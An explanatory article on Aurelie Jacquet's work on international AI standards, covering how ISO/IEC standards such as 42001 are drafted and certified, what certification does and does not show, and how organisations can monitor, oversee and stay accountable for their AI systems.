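# Aurelie Jacquet on international AI standards as a tool of responsible AI governance

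## Aurelie Jacquet's career and how international AI standards are made

Aurelie Jacquet is a lawyer and consultant who chairs Australia's national committee on artificial intelligence (AI) standards and heads the country's delegation to the international committee that writes them. She mainly argues that countries will never share one AI law but can share one set of working practices, and that international standards should set out those practices. Firms in Sydney and Singapore can then follow different laws while using the same controls on their AI systems. Controls are specific measures that reduce or manage a risk, such as monitoring a model.

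An international standard is a document of agreed requirements or guidance that is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Jacquet said in early 2026 on the podcast Technology and Security that she had "never seen the world adopting one regulation ever", and described her work as building bridges between countries that regulate differently. In *Implementing GenAI responsibly*, a set of slides from her consultancy, Jacquet (2024) wrote that a robust, repeatable process combined with international recognition lets organisations expand their use of AI responsibly.

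### From litigation to standards

Jacquet began as a litigator and worked in international arbitration, where the parties to a dispute can choose the forum and the rules that govern it. She cites that experience to explain why she expects no single AI law. She later moved into finance and handled compliance for algorithmic traders, whose software places orders on a market automatically. Much of what she now says about monitoring AI draws on that job. She has also worked in the privacy function of a large organisation. On Technology and Security, she recalled that organisations found it very hard to apply guidance from the British data-protection regulator, which set out four or five ways of explaining data use to different kinds of people. Throughout her work on AI, she makes a similar complaint that a policy does little until somebody turns it into steps that staff can follow.

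Jacquet became interested in AI in 2016, according to Data Futurology's *Standardisation and Governance of AI with Aurelie Jacquet* (2021), the summary of a podcast interview. She saw that the legal initiatives on AI were all happening overseas, turned to standards, and pushed for Australia to join the international work. She chairs IT-043, a committee of the national standards body, Standards Australia, which forms the Australian position on AI standards. The summary mistakenly introduces her as chair of Standards Australia itself.

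In 2021 the European Commission appointed Jacquet as an expert for its international outreach on AI. In November 2022, Trend (2022), in *Think tank to help Australian business scale AI*, profiled her for the national science agency CSIRO as the new leader of the AI at Scale think tank. The government-backed National AI Centre set up the think tank to help companies move AI from trials into daily business. By then she was also a principal research consultant at Data61, CSIRO's digital research arm, and an expert in an OECD working group on classifying AI systems and their risks. She had also co-chaired the development of a certification programme for AI under the World Economic Forum. She still led the think tank in February 2024, when the federal government put her on its temporary AI Expert Group. In early 2026 she was chief executive of Ethical AI Consulting and sat on the New South Wales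 government's AI assessment committee.

Jacquet earns her living advising firms on the practices she promotes. Her clients have included companies in the ASX 20, the twenty largest on the Australian stock exchange, and in the American Fortune 500. On the podcast she mentioned working recently with Amazon Web Services on a published guide to building AI systems responsibly, and with Commonwealth Bank on a report about its use of AI. Any company that decides it needs an AI standard is a possible client for her, since she helped to write one. This financial interest does not make her wrong, and her advisory work is how she knows where companies get stuck. But her claim that standards work in practice needs support from people who do not sell the advice.

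### Who writes a standard, and how

The standards Jacquet works on are published by two bodies in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their members are national standards bodies, one for each country, rather than companies or individuals. In 2017 their joint committee on information technology created a subcommittee for AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Australia formed a corresponding committee, IT-043, in late 2018. According to Standards Australia's *Developing Standards for Artificial Intelligence* (2019), stakeholders had asked for a "mirror committee" to give the country a voice and a vote in SC 42, and IT-043 drew its members from government, industry and academia.

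A standard begins as a proposal, and the national bodies vote on whether to take it up. If they approve it, a working group of experts from the member countries writes a draft, with a named editor in charge of the text. SC 42 has working groups on basic concepts, data, trustworthiness, use cases and computing methods, plus a joint group on governance. The draft then goes out to the national committees. Each committee collects objections and proposed wording at home and sends them back as comments, which the working group has to settle before it issues the next version. A body like IT-043 does most of its work at this stage, since it has to turn the views of banks, software firms, academics and officials into one Australian position.

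Later drafts go to a formal ballot. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' procedural rules, a draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. ISO and IEC then publish it, and each country decides whether to adopt it as a national standard. Australia adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, which sets out how an organisation should make policy, manage risk, check results and improve. The international version came out in December 2023. Standards Australia (2024) announced the national version on 16 February, and the catalogue entry for *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (Standards Australia, 2024) lists it as an identical adoption under IT-043.

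Developing a standard takes years. In June 2019 Standards Australia listed the standard on AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, as a working draft, and Jacquet's slides date its publication to 2022. The guidance on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, was then an approved project without a draft, and the slides date its publication to 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two publications. Jacquet responds to the worry about speed by arguing that the move from older AI to generative AI and then to AI agents calls for small adaptations of the same practices. Her argument is more plausible for a standard on how to run an organisation than for one on how to test a model.

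*Negotiating technical standards for artificial intelligence* (Hogeveen, Basu and colleagues, 2024), a guide for diplomats and technologists, describes an ideal process in which a broad community agrees on the text, experts decide on technical grounds, and a recognised body approves the result. Hogeveen and colleagues do not think this process makes a standard neutral, because people negotiate standards and the text "inevitably" carries their beliefs and values. They point to the rivalry between the United States and China, companies that want their own practices or patented technology to become the norm, and groups that want to protect privacy and consumers.

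According to the biographies for ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions on 12 and 14 June*, the project editor of ISO/IEC 42001, Marta Janczarski, was Microsoft's national standards officer for Ireland. Peter Deussen, who held the same post for Germany, edited SC 42 documents on risk management and impact assessment. Large companies can pay people to spend years on a draft, and those people often know the subject best. They also have an interest in requirements that their employer can already meet. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks and takes part in the ISO work, uses the truism that "standards are made by those in the room" to recruit new participants.

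### Standards, laws and certificates

The state can punish anyone who breaks a law made by a parliament or a regulator, but nobody has a general duty to follow a standard. Standards Australia set out the steps in between in its 2019 paper, as a spectrum of government intervention. An industry may adopt a standard by itself, a government may endorse it, or a regulation may make it compulsory by naming it. Even a standard that no law mentions may help a judge decide what counted as reasonable care.

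Certification is an independent body's written confirmation that something, such as a company's system for managing AI, meets the requirements of a standard. ISO and IEC write standards but leave certification to other organisations. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body is competent. In Germany, the accrediting organisation is DAkkS. One of its officers, Susanne Kuch, led the drafting of ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

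### The 2020 Roadmap

Australia's plan for taking part in this work began with the May 2018 federal budget, in which the government announced a four-year AI package. The package included three reports: an ethics framework and a technology roadmap from Data61, and a standards roadmap from Standards Australia. Standards Australia opened its consultation in June 2019, scheduled roundtables in six cities and took submissions until the end of July. It had planned to finish in September, but the *Artificial Intelligence Standards Roadmap: Making Australia's Voice Heard* came out on 12 March 2020. According to Standards Australia (2020), the federal industry department commissioned the roadmap.

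Most of the Roadmap's recommendations concerned who should take part in developing AI standards. According to Sadler, in *An Aussie voice in AI standards*, it recommended that the government nominate experts and broaden the membership of the AI committee, which lacked people from sectors such as agriculture and resources. It also recommended closer cooperation with leading countries, more attention to privacy and security, and that fairness, inclusion and social trust inform every decision on AI standards. More concretely, it proposed harmonising privacy standards across borders and working on a management-system standard for AI.

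The management-system standard now exists, and Australia adopted it within about two months. *Australia adopts pioneering standard for AI management* (Mitchell, 2024) reports that experts from more than 50 countries worked on the text, so it is hard to tell how much the Roadmap contributed. Progress on membership looks weaker. Standards Australia's *New report a call to arms for industry, government* (2022) included a warning that Australia risked losing ground unless government, industry and standards bodies worked together on emerging technologies. The Roadmap had made a similar request two years earlier. A review of Australian standards development found continuing problems with slow drafting, and with representation and conflicts of interest on committees, according to an April summary by RIMPA (2026), an association of records managers. The review covered the whole national system, so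 it is only indirect evidence about IT-043. The OECD's *Standards Australia* (2025), an entry in its register of AI policies, lists the Roadmap as non-binding and complete. "Complete" can only safely be taken to mean that the project ended, not that its recommendations were carried out.

Jacquet's part in the Roadmap is unclear. Standards Australia's announcement does not mention her. Its account of the launch, *AI* (2020), thanks "the committee" as a whole and names two panellists, neither of them Jacquet. She was pressing for Australian participation in these years and by January 2021 was being introduced as a chair, so she may well have contributed, but it would be a mistake to call the Roadmap hers.

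### From a dozen projects to the Sydney plenary

SC 42's programme has grown fast. The June 2019 consultation paper lists twelve projects, two of them on big data. Jacquet's 2024 slides list 25 published standards and 31 in development. In October 2025 Standards Australia hosted the committee's plenary, the meeting of all its members, in Sydney, and reported 39 published standards and 45 in development (Standards Australia, 2025).

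These totals measure output rather than use, and they combine different kinds of document. Several titles on Jacquet's slides are technical reports, which describe a problem such as bias without setting requirements. The slides list only one "pathway to certification", the management-system standard.

The organisers expected more than 180 experts in Sydney. Jacquet called the event a testament to the leadership of the national committee, which had worked with 49 other countries since 2017. Her slides give the number of countries involved as 64, which may include observers that follow the work without a full vote. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft were among the sponsors. Sponsoring a meeting does not give a company votes in SC 42, but it is another sign of how close large AI suppliers are to the people who write AI standards.

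### Why Australia should help write them

Standards Australia wrote in 2019 that Australia should be "not just a taker of standards but also a maker", and the Roadmap repeated the line. The reasoning starts from trade. Australia buys most of its AI from abroad, often off the shelf, so the standards foreign developers follow determine what Australian hospitals and banks receive. Australian firms that sell AI overseas also need to meet standards their customers recognise.

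Jacquet makes the same case by pointing to the supply chain. She told Trend in 2022 that an AI system can sit anywhere in that chain and learn from data collected anywhere, so a purely national view of regulation will miss much of what matters. In 2026 she said that Australia's rules, compliance work and best practice were already tied to those of other countries. "We cannot be a taker," she said, arguing that Australia has to shape the standards or have a very hard time living with them.

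This holds only if foreign standards reach Australian firms whether or not Australia helps to write them, and if Australians who take part can change the text. There is good reason to believe the first condition is met. Jacquet's example is ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, which corporate buyers around the world routinely ask about before they sign a contract. Standards Australia also used a figure in 2019 that standards or related regulations affect up to 80 per cent of world trade, but this is weaker support than it seems because the figure comes from a 1999 OECD paper.

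There is less evidence of influence. Jacquet says that Australia "shaped international best practice" and points to work on a standard that sets out the key controls for AI systems, but she does not name a clause that Australia changed. Outsiders can rarely check, because ISO committees share their working drafts and comments only with members. Australia has one vote among dozens. Arguably, a mid-sized importer loses little by letting others draft standards and adopting the good ones. This argument has some force where Australia's interests match those of larger democracies, but less where they differ, for instance on the needs of mining and farming, the industries that the Roadmap found missing from the committee.

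Taking part in the drafting is also useful even when participants don't get the wording they want. They learn what each requirement is for and what the committee meant by it, and Australian companies can hire them, as several have hired Jacquet.

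## ISO/IEC 42001 and what certification can show

Much of Jacquet's argument rests on ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI. Any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI can apply it, from a sole trader to a government department. The standard covers how the organisation runs its AI work and contains no tests for individual systems, such as a chatbot or a credit model.

### What a company has to do

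The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) adopts the international text without changes, so its requirements are the same as those that apply elsewhere. A company first decides which of its activities the management system will cover and documents that scope. It has to consider its legal and contractual duties and the needs of the people its AI affects, but it can still choose a narrow scope. The AIQI Consortium, an industry group, says in its guide *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* that a single department can count as the organisation.

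Top management then adopts an AI policy, supplies the staff and money, and makes someone responsible for reporting on how well the management system works.

For the risk assessment, the company sets criteria for the risks it will accept. It identifies what could go wrong, estimates the consequences and likelihood, and ranks the risks. Its method has to produce consistent and comparable results when staff repeat the assessment. A separate impact assessment covers what an AI system could do to individuals and society, including through foreseeable misuse, and the company uses those findings in the risk assessment. The separate step is useful because a loan model may pose little risk to a bank and still seriously harm an applicant it wrongly rejects.

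The company next chooses its controls. An annex lists 38 of them in nine groups, covering topics including testing, monitoring, event logs, data quality, suppliers and a channel for staff to raise concerns. The company must compare its choices with this list, but it can leave controls out or add others. It records every choice, with reasons, in a statement of applicability. Management then approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk.

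Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company decides how much risk is acceptable. The control on testing requires it to define its tests and the criteria for using them, but the standard sets no pass mark. Two certified suppliers could sell similar chatbots and tolerate very different error rates.

Internal auditors check at planned intervals whether the company follows the standard and its own rules, and whether the arrangements work in practice. When they find a failure, the company has to correct it, look for the cause, check for similar problems elsewhere and review whether the fix worked. If a chatbot quotes last year's interest rate, for instance, the company has to correct the answer, find out why nobody updated the source, and check whether other products draw on it.

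### The external audit

A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which audits it in two stages. The auditors first review the company's documents and judge whether it is ready. They then interview staff and examine records to check whether daily practice matches the documents. Certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, a 2026 comparison of governance frameworks.

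A certificate issued to the Danish company Auditdata (2026) illustrates how much the wording affects what certification can show. It covers the use of AI to support software development and product improvement, as well as consulting and internal processes. A buyer would still need to ask whether that scope includes AI features inside the products. The certificate cites a dated version of the statement of applicability and requires the first surveillance audit by April 2027. It also states that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services".

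SC 42 also prepared a standard for auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, which came out in July 2025. It adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The rules cover auditors' competence, conflicts of interest, how long an audit should take and what the certificate should contain (ISO, 2025). The company under audit pays the auditor, so without these rules a certification body could win customers by sending cheap, inexperienced staff for a couple of days.

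Accreditation bodies check the certifiers in turn. The British standards and certification company BSI (2026) announced in March that American, British and Dutch bodies had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001. But some well-known certificates are older than the international standard that specifies what an auditor of AI management should know. BSI certified the consultancy KPMG Australia in 2024, and Amazon Web Services announced its certificate that November. Their auditors worked under the general rules for management systems.

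### Jacquet's case for certification

In *The moment “responsible AI” becomes real*, Hamer (2026) reports from an interview with Jacquet that she values standards when they define the baseline controls, "the must do", without prescribing every step. A company can then fit the controls into the way its teams already work.

Jacquet expects buyers to do much of the enforcing. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, so a supplier can ignore it without being fined but may lose a contract. She wants buyers to ask suppliers about it as routinely as they ask about ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard. The two standards share a structure, so a company can extend its existing ISO/IEC 27001 reviews and audits to AI.

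In her third argument, Jacquet said on *Technology and Security* that nobody can guarantee that people will trust AI, because everyone trusts differently. She said a better aim, which she credited to British work, is "justified trust", or trust based on good evidence. Certification provides some of that evidence, and people can then decide for themselves whether to use the system.

Jacquet sums up the case for standards as the 3Rs: a process should be *robust*, *repeatable* and internationally *recognised*. ISO/IEC 42001 supports repeatability by requiring comparable risk assessments. Recognition means that a buyer in another country can accept the certificate without commissioning a new audit. Robustness is the hardest to verify, because a company can consistently follow a weak process and still hold a certificate that buyers everywhere recognise.

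Her slides also sort SC 42's standards by whether they deal with data, the model or the organisation. For managing risk, Jacquet lists the following:

| Part | Question | Standards |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Is the data good enough for an AI system? | ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality |
| Model | How can developers build in safety functions? | ISO/IEC TR 5469 on functional safety; TS 8200 on controllability; 24029 on the robustness of neural networks; TS 29119-11 on testing |
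| Organisation | What are the risks, and who oversees them? | ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management; 38507 on governance; 42001 on the management system |

This map helps a company that does not know where to start. It also shows how much a certificate leaves out, since ISO/IEC 42001 is in the organisation row and a company can meet it without applying every standard in the other two rows. Even some standards about organisations do not lead to certificates. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) classes ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of individual AI systems, as guidance only.

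### A bank buys a chatbot

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about fees and home loans, and one bidder holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Suppliers already use certificates to sell such products. In *SA's first ISO-certified CX provider for AI*, von Maltitz (2026), chief executive of the South African customer-service technology company 1Stream, asks whether businesses can trust the AI that speaks to their customers, and presents the company's certificate as independent verification.

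The bank can reasonably infer that outside auditors found a working system for assessing risks, assigning responsibility and correcting failures. It can also expect auditors to return within a year. This saves the bank from asking the supplier many basic questions itself.

The bank should then check whether the scope includes the chatbot. When AWS announced its certificate in 2024, the scope covered four named services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. A customer using another Amazon AI service could not assume that the certificate applied. The bank should also ask for the statement of applicability. If the supplier left out the control on event logs, the bank should ask why, because it may need those logs when a customer complains.

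Certification does not establish that the chatbot gives correct answers. Suppose the supplier accepts an error rate of up to 5 per cent, tests the chatbot carefully, measures 4 per cent and documents everything. If the bank's customers ask 20,000 questions a day, they will still receive about 800 wrong answers. An auditor can ask how the supplier chose its limit, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not set an acceptable error rate. The bank has to decide what it can accept, and a mistake about branch opening hours matters much less than one about the cost of leaving a fixed-rate loan.

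The bank therefore has to test the chatbot with its own products and customers in mind. Its testers should try to extract other people's account details, check that the chatbot passes customers in financial difficulty to a human, and see how well it understands people with limited English. They will have to repeat these tests whenever the supplier changes the underlying model. Jacquet would surely agree that checks must continue, since she told Hamer that a company can't leave AI "in the wild" unless it wants surprises.

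### Certifying a company or certifying a system

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it therefore does not establish that any particular AI system is safe, lawful or fair. Jacquet does not always distinguish between certifying a management system and certifying an AI system. On Technology and Security, she described certifying that an AI system has the right controls in place. Similarly, *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which she co-authored, called the then-unfinished standard a pathway to "the certification of AI systems".

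Her wording can fairly be defended, since she was explaining a technical field to a general audience and many of the controls do concern particular systems. A company has to plan how it will test and monitor each system, and auditors can examine the records. A certificate is therefore indirect evidence about the systems within its scope.

Even so, the distinction limits how much trust certification can justify. The bank has some reason to trust its supplier to look for problems and respond to them, but much less reason to trust the chatbot's answer about a loan. The bank's customers have even less to go on, because they will probably never see the scope or the statement of applicability.

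The comparison with ISO/IEC 27001 has a similar weakness. A company that asks about information security mainly wants to know whether its supplier will look after data properly, which depends heavily on how the supplier runs its business. A company buying a chatbot also wants good answers. Good management makes those answers more likely, but a well-run supplier can still sell a model that suits the task badly.

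Product-level schemes could fill part of this gap. ISO/IEC 17065 sets requirements for bodies that certify products, processes and services, and ISO explains that such a scheme can reuse an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid duplicate tests. The Fraunhofer institutes in Germany have produced a catalogue for assessing individual AI applications. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes the catalogue as having detailed criteria for an application's technical characteristics and operation. Such an assessment is much closer to what the bank needs, but it does not by itself produce an independent certificate.

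Jacquet was also an expert adviser to the Responsible AI Institute, an American non-profit that set out to build an accredited certification programme for AI under the umbrella of the World Economic Forum. Her biography for the ISO/IEC JTC 1 workshop, written while ISO/IEC 42001 was still in draft, described the programme as the world's first of its kind and still in development. Her involvement suggests that she saw a need for more than a management-system standard. But the bank cannot rely on a programme that is still in development, and the institute's mark has not become a routine requirement in procurement as ISO/IEC 27001 has.

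Certifying AI products is difficult because they keep changing. A supplier may replace a chatbot's model several times while a certificate is in force. The AIQI Consortium acknowledges that no widely adopted standard fully deals with keeping performance consistent when developers retrain a model or switch technologies. A management system at least continues to operate from one version to the next. The bank would benefit most from having both a certificate for the supplier's process and new test results for each important version of the chatbot.

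### Cost, paperwork and forged certificates

In the *Pattern Catalogue*, a collection of responsible-AI practices from published sources, Lu and colleagues warn that people may forge certificates and that certification is usually complex, costly and slow. They also discuss trust marks, simple seals that show consumers a product has met some standard. A mark can help a little-known small company, but consumers may not believe that products with the mark behave any better.

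Buyers can guard against forged certificates by using CertSearch, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) database, to check whether an accredited certificate is valid. IAF also offers alerts when a certification body suspends or withdraws a certificate. The database and alerts protect only buyers who use them, and they do not help when a genuine certificate has a misleadingly narrow scope.

Cost is harder to deal with, because the audit fee is only part of it. Staff also have to write procedures, gather records and prepare for the auditors' visit. Companies that already have other management systems have less to do. The logistics company TVS SCS UK, the subject of *TVS Sidekick* (2025), began work on ISO/IEC 42001 for its AI assistant by mapping the requirements to its existing systems, and could then reuse much of its information-security work. A start-up without such systems has to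 build them from nothing. The small firms that could gain most from a recognised certificate may therefore find it hardest to afford.

There is also good reason to worry about box-ticking. Of the 38 controls in the annex, 25 require the organisation to document something. The AIQI Consortium says a new company may be able to obtain certification before it is fully operational if it can show suitable policies, procedures and governance. Auditors can then learn very little about how the company behaves when a real product fails. The standard guards against empty paperwork by requiring a company to monitor whether its controls work and correct them when they don't. How much protection this gives depends on how willing the auditor is to look beyond the documents.

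In Hamer's account, Jacquet answers that standards help only if they make delivery easier. A baseline that teams can reuse should spare them from inventing a new process for every project. Her condition is sensible, and it concedes a good deal to the critics, since a certified company whose procedures only slow its staff down has not gained what she promises. But she offers no measurements of how often certification makes delivery easier. Companies could supply some by comparing, before and after they adopt the standard, how long they take to approve an AI project and how many serious faults they find after launch, and publishing the results.

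### Uptake and results

Few organisations hold the certificate so far. NovelVista, a training company, cites estimates of about 350 worldwide by mid-2026, while the compliance-software company ISMS.online put the number below 500 early in the year. Both companies have a commercial interest in the standard, and NovelVista notes that ISO keeps no official consolidated count. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. That standard has had about two decades to spread, so the gap does not mean that ISO/IEC 42001 has failed. But a buyer who required the AI certificate today would exclude most suppliers.

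Professional firms have been among the early adopters. According to the International Accounting Bulletin, KPMG Australia set up a team in February 2024 to prepare for its audit, which covered governance, project management and the use of AI in daily work. The law firm Clayton Utz followed in 2026. *Clayton Utz secures ISO 42001 AI management certification in Australian first* (So, 2026) describes that certificate as an Australian first, which can only be true in a narrower sense, perhaps among law firms. These firms sell advice and depend on clients' confidence, so they have reason to seek a certificate even if it changes little about their AI.

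There is even less evidence on results. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, notes that accredited certification began only in 2024–2025. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a way of scoring AI risks, cites research suggesting that adopting the standard can improve ethical governance and readiness for digital change. These benefits are plausible and fit Jacquet's experience of companies that struggle to turn policies into practice, but they don't show that certified companies' AI makes fewer errors or harms fewer people.

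A convincing study would compare incidents at certified companies with incidents at similar companies that had not sought certification. It would have to allow for the likelihood that careful companies apply first and the chance that certified companies report more incidents because they look harder for them. Researchers would struggle to run that comparison now because only a few hundred certificates exist, and none is much more than two years old.

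## Managing AI risk and accountability inside an organisation

Jacquet thinks most organisations already have much of what they need to manage AI. Banks, hospitals and government departments employ people who look after privacy, security, purchasing and risk. She told Hamer that organisations should build on this work and not "reinvent the wheel". In Hamer's account, staff who have to follow a separate system for AI will bypass it when they face a deadline.

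Jacquet describes the rest of her method across her interviews and slides. An organisation chooses a specific use for AI, decides how much risk it will accept and defines an acceptable range of performance. It then monitors the system, keeps a safer alternative ready to replace it and plans for incidents.

### Choosing what to build

A use case is a specific job for an AI system, such as flagging suspicious card payments. For each one, Jacquet wants teams to ask what the law requires of the product, whether they have or can get the right data, and whether anyone needs the result. On *Technology and Security* she said that hospitals keep receiving badly designed systems that staff don't adopt. She also said that about three-quarters of AI incidents happen because organisations did not understand the requirements of their own product or service. She gave no source for the figure, so it is best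 read as an impression from her practice.

Sometimes the team should not use AI at all. In the *Pattern Catalogue*, Lu and colleagues point out that simple rules may be cheaper and more predictable.

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk an organisation is willing to take. Jacquet's example is emotion recognition, software that tries to infer people's feelings. Some organisations judged it too inaccurate and banned it. Others might decide differently, but a clear decision keeps a project team from working for months on something its managers will reject.

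### Lessons from algorithmic trading

Jacquet traces monitoring, fail-safes and incident planning directly to her compliance work with algorithmic traders around the time of the global financial crisis. The other steps come more from her work with privacy teams and software builders.

Jacquet advises organisations to "monitor, monitor, monitor" their AI systems. Trading firms that did not watch how their algorithms behaved had to reconstruct afterwards what had gone wrong. Most other companies had never needed to watch a product this closely, because they could release it and wait for customer feedback. The performance of early AI systems dropped over time, and companies could tell from monitoring when to retrain the model. With generative AI, the supplier often changes the model, so the customer has to check that it still does its job.

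Monitoring is useful only if somebody has decided what counts as a problem. In her slides, Jacquet recommends setting an acceptable range of variation in performance and adapting the controls as needed, which she calls keeping AI on a "tight leash". Trading firms do something similar when they limit the size of orders or losses, though this example is not in her slides.

Traders also had a "red button". Jacquet prefers the term fail-safe, meaning a way to stop the algorithm and also to replace it with something safer. People in the industry still want such controls. In The TRADE's *AI offers many industry advantages, but robust regulation is essential*, Ovidiu Campean, a product director at the London Stock Exchange Group, calls for human intervention, oversight and kill switches. The same experience is a reason to plan for incidents, since a system that automates thousands of decisions can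 also quickly make thousands of mistakes.

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, largely supports Jacquet's view. FMSB (2026) concludes that existing controls on models and algorithmic trading already manage many of the risks of AI in trading. It also recommends a greater focus on monitoring what models produce, because there are practical limits to explaining how complex models reach their decisions. This is good evidence about trading firms, which have had years to build those controls, but weaker evidence about a hospital or a retailer.

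Jacquet acknowledges one weakness in the analogy. Exchanges record trades digitally, and a regulator can ask a firm to justify what its algorithm did. AI agents that buy and sell for people will also push one another's prices, but mostly out of sight. In her example, a shopper's agent offers to buy tennis shoes, and an agent the shopper cannot see drives up the price. She expects governments to respond by requiring registers of AI systems and records of their dealings. She does not expect companies to reveal their models, because traders never revealed theirs.

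She also hopes companies will test agents in a digital twin, a simulated copy of a business and its processes. This could reveal some bad interactions before release, although the simulation will include only the kinds of agents its designers thought of.

The law is another difference. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II* examines RTS 6, the rules for investment firms' algorithmic trading under a European directive that took effect in January 2018. One requirement of RTS 6 is that firms can cancel all their outstanding orders immediately, so a trading firm in Europe has a kill switch partly because the law requires one. Jacquet's best example of good practice may therefore support binding rules as much as voluntary standards.

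Trading losses are also easy to see. A bad trade loses a measurable amount of money, often within seconds. But when a bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person may go elsewhere, and the bank will see no loss in its figures.

### A fraud model misses its target

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to catch card fraud (the numbers here are invented). Criminals attempt 1,000 fraudulent payments a week, and the model normally stops 940 of them. Before launch, the bank agreed to replace the model if its detection rate fell below 90 per cent. One week the model stops only 860, so 140 fraudulent payments get through instead of the usual 60.

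| Who acts | What they do | What the bank records |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring analyst | Checks that the fall is real and alerts the head of card fraud | Time of the alert, model version and detection rate |
| Head of card fraud | Replaces the model with a set of fixed rules | The decision, the reason and the time of the switch |
| Customer service team | Contacts and refunds the victims | Customers affected and money lost |
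| Data scientists | Find that criminals have moved to small payments at new online shops, and retrain the model | The cause, the new training data and the test results |
| Independent reviewer | Tests the retrained model and decides whether it can return | The reviewer's name, the decision and any conditions |

The fixed rules hold every payment to an online shop that the customer has not used before. They stop 910 of the 1,000 fraudulent payments, which is back above the limit, but they also block 6,000 honest payments a week, compared with 2,000 under the model. The bank can probably tolerate this for a few days if it has enough people to answer the phones, and it needs to check that before the model fails.

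The detection rate also takes time to measure, because some customers notice a fraud only when they read their statements. The analyst should therefore also watch for earlier signs of trouble, such as a sudden drop in the number of payments the model flags.

### Accountability and oversight

Jacquet told Hamer that people often confuse accountability with oversight. The head of card fraud is accountable for the model and has to answer for what happens to customers. The analyst and the reviewer oversee the model by watching it and challenging decisions about it. Better oversight makes accountability easier, but the organisation still has to answer for anything that goes wrong.

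Jacquet wants accountability to stay with the part of the business that uses the system. The card-fraud team knows its customers and can judge whether blocking 6,000 legitimate payments is worth it. A central AI committee would know much less about that choice.

Jacquet calls the opposite arrangement "committee lock". A proposal goes from the privacy committee to the security committee to the risk committee and back, and nobody has the authority to decide. In the fraud example, victims would keep losing money until the next meeting. Hamer adds that slow approval encourages staff to experiment with AI informally, with nobody checking.

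Drawing on their work with industry, Lu, Luo and colleagues (2023) report in *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services* that companies set up separate committees for different risks, which then compete for resources and rarely connect their findings. They add that few companies have enough experts to examine each AI project closely, so companies rely heavily on project teams' self-assessments.

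Giving one manager the decision removes the delay, but a manager with a sales target may be too quick to approve a profitable system. Companies therefore still need independent reviewers who can object, and a rule for who makes the final decision when they do.

Oversight also fails if the overseer accepts an AI system's output without questioning it. Jacquet named "nudging and oversight" when asked on Technology and Security about underappreciated risks for government in 2026. A nudge steers people's choices without forcing them, as when a charity shows larger suggested donations to someone it has identified as generous. She worries that AI will nudge the people who are supposed to check it.

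Jacquet's best example is a free legal centre that turns a client away because an AI system estimates that the case has a 1 per cent chance of success. The lawyers might have won, but because nobody argues the case, nobody finds out whether the estimate was wrong.

Jacquet recommends giving staff time to think and to challenge what they see, but admits she has no complete answer. She doubts people can oversee every system all the time, so organisations have to choose carefully where to put human overseers. Limits a company sets before launch help a little, because a chatbot's persuasive explanation does not change a detection rate of 86 per cent, but the legal centre has no such number to rely on.

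### What boards need to know

Jacquet tells directors not to be scared of the technology. They know their business better than anyone, and she thinks they should approach AI the way a litigator approaches a case about aviation or construction, by learning the basics quickly and asking good questions. In the fraud example, a director could ask who can switch off the model on a Sunday night and when somebody last tested the replacement.

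Jacquet suggests having one board member who follows AI closely. This would help directors deal with a noisy market, but the other directors may then leave every AI question to that person. She also wants boards to make sure that risk and compliance staff learn about AI before the company expands its use. As systems start to depend on one another, the company needs a map of those connections, because a change to one model can affect several others.

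One of her tips is to turn off AI note-takers when a board discusses a lawsuit with its lawyers. She said that recent American court decisions suggest that legal advice may lose its confidentiality if somebody feeds it into an AI system. The board could therefore be creating evidence for the other side. Australian courts may not follow those decisions, but turning off the note-taker is an easy precaution.

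ISO/IEC 38507, published in 2022, is the international standard on what AI means for boards. It builds on ISO/IEC 38500, the general standard on governing information technology, under which directors should evaluate how the organisation uses technology, direct its managers and monitor the results. ISO/IEC 38507 applies this approach to AI, and the board remains accountable for decisions the organisation makes using AI. The standard offers only guidance, so an auditor cannot certify a board against it.

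### The Pattern Catalogue

Companies that accept this advice still need specific measures to choose from, which the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* collects as "patterns", a software engineering term for reusable solutions to common problems. Jacquet is the last of its six authors, so the catalogue is better evidence of what she supports than of her own ideas.

Lu and colleagues searched for material published up to the end of July 2022, using terms from Australia's AI ethics principles. They reviewed 205 academic items and 69 others, mostly from companies and governments, and sorted the solutions into three groups:

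- **Governance patterns** cover whole industries, organisations and teams. One is a contract that specifies who answers for what when a system misbehaves.
- **Process patterns** cover the stages of development, from requirements to operation. One is releasing a new version to a small group of users first.
- **Product patterns** are features of the system itself. An "AI mode switcher" lets people turn off the AI, and an "ethical black box" records what the system did, like a flight recorder.

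The mode switcher is similar to Jacquet's fail-safe, and the black box is similar to the records she wants agents to leave. The catalogue gives drawbacks for many of the patterns, such as the stress that accountability contracts may cause employees.

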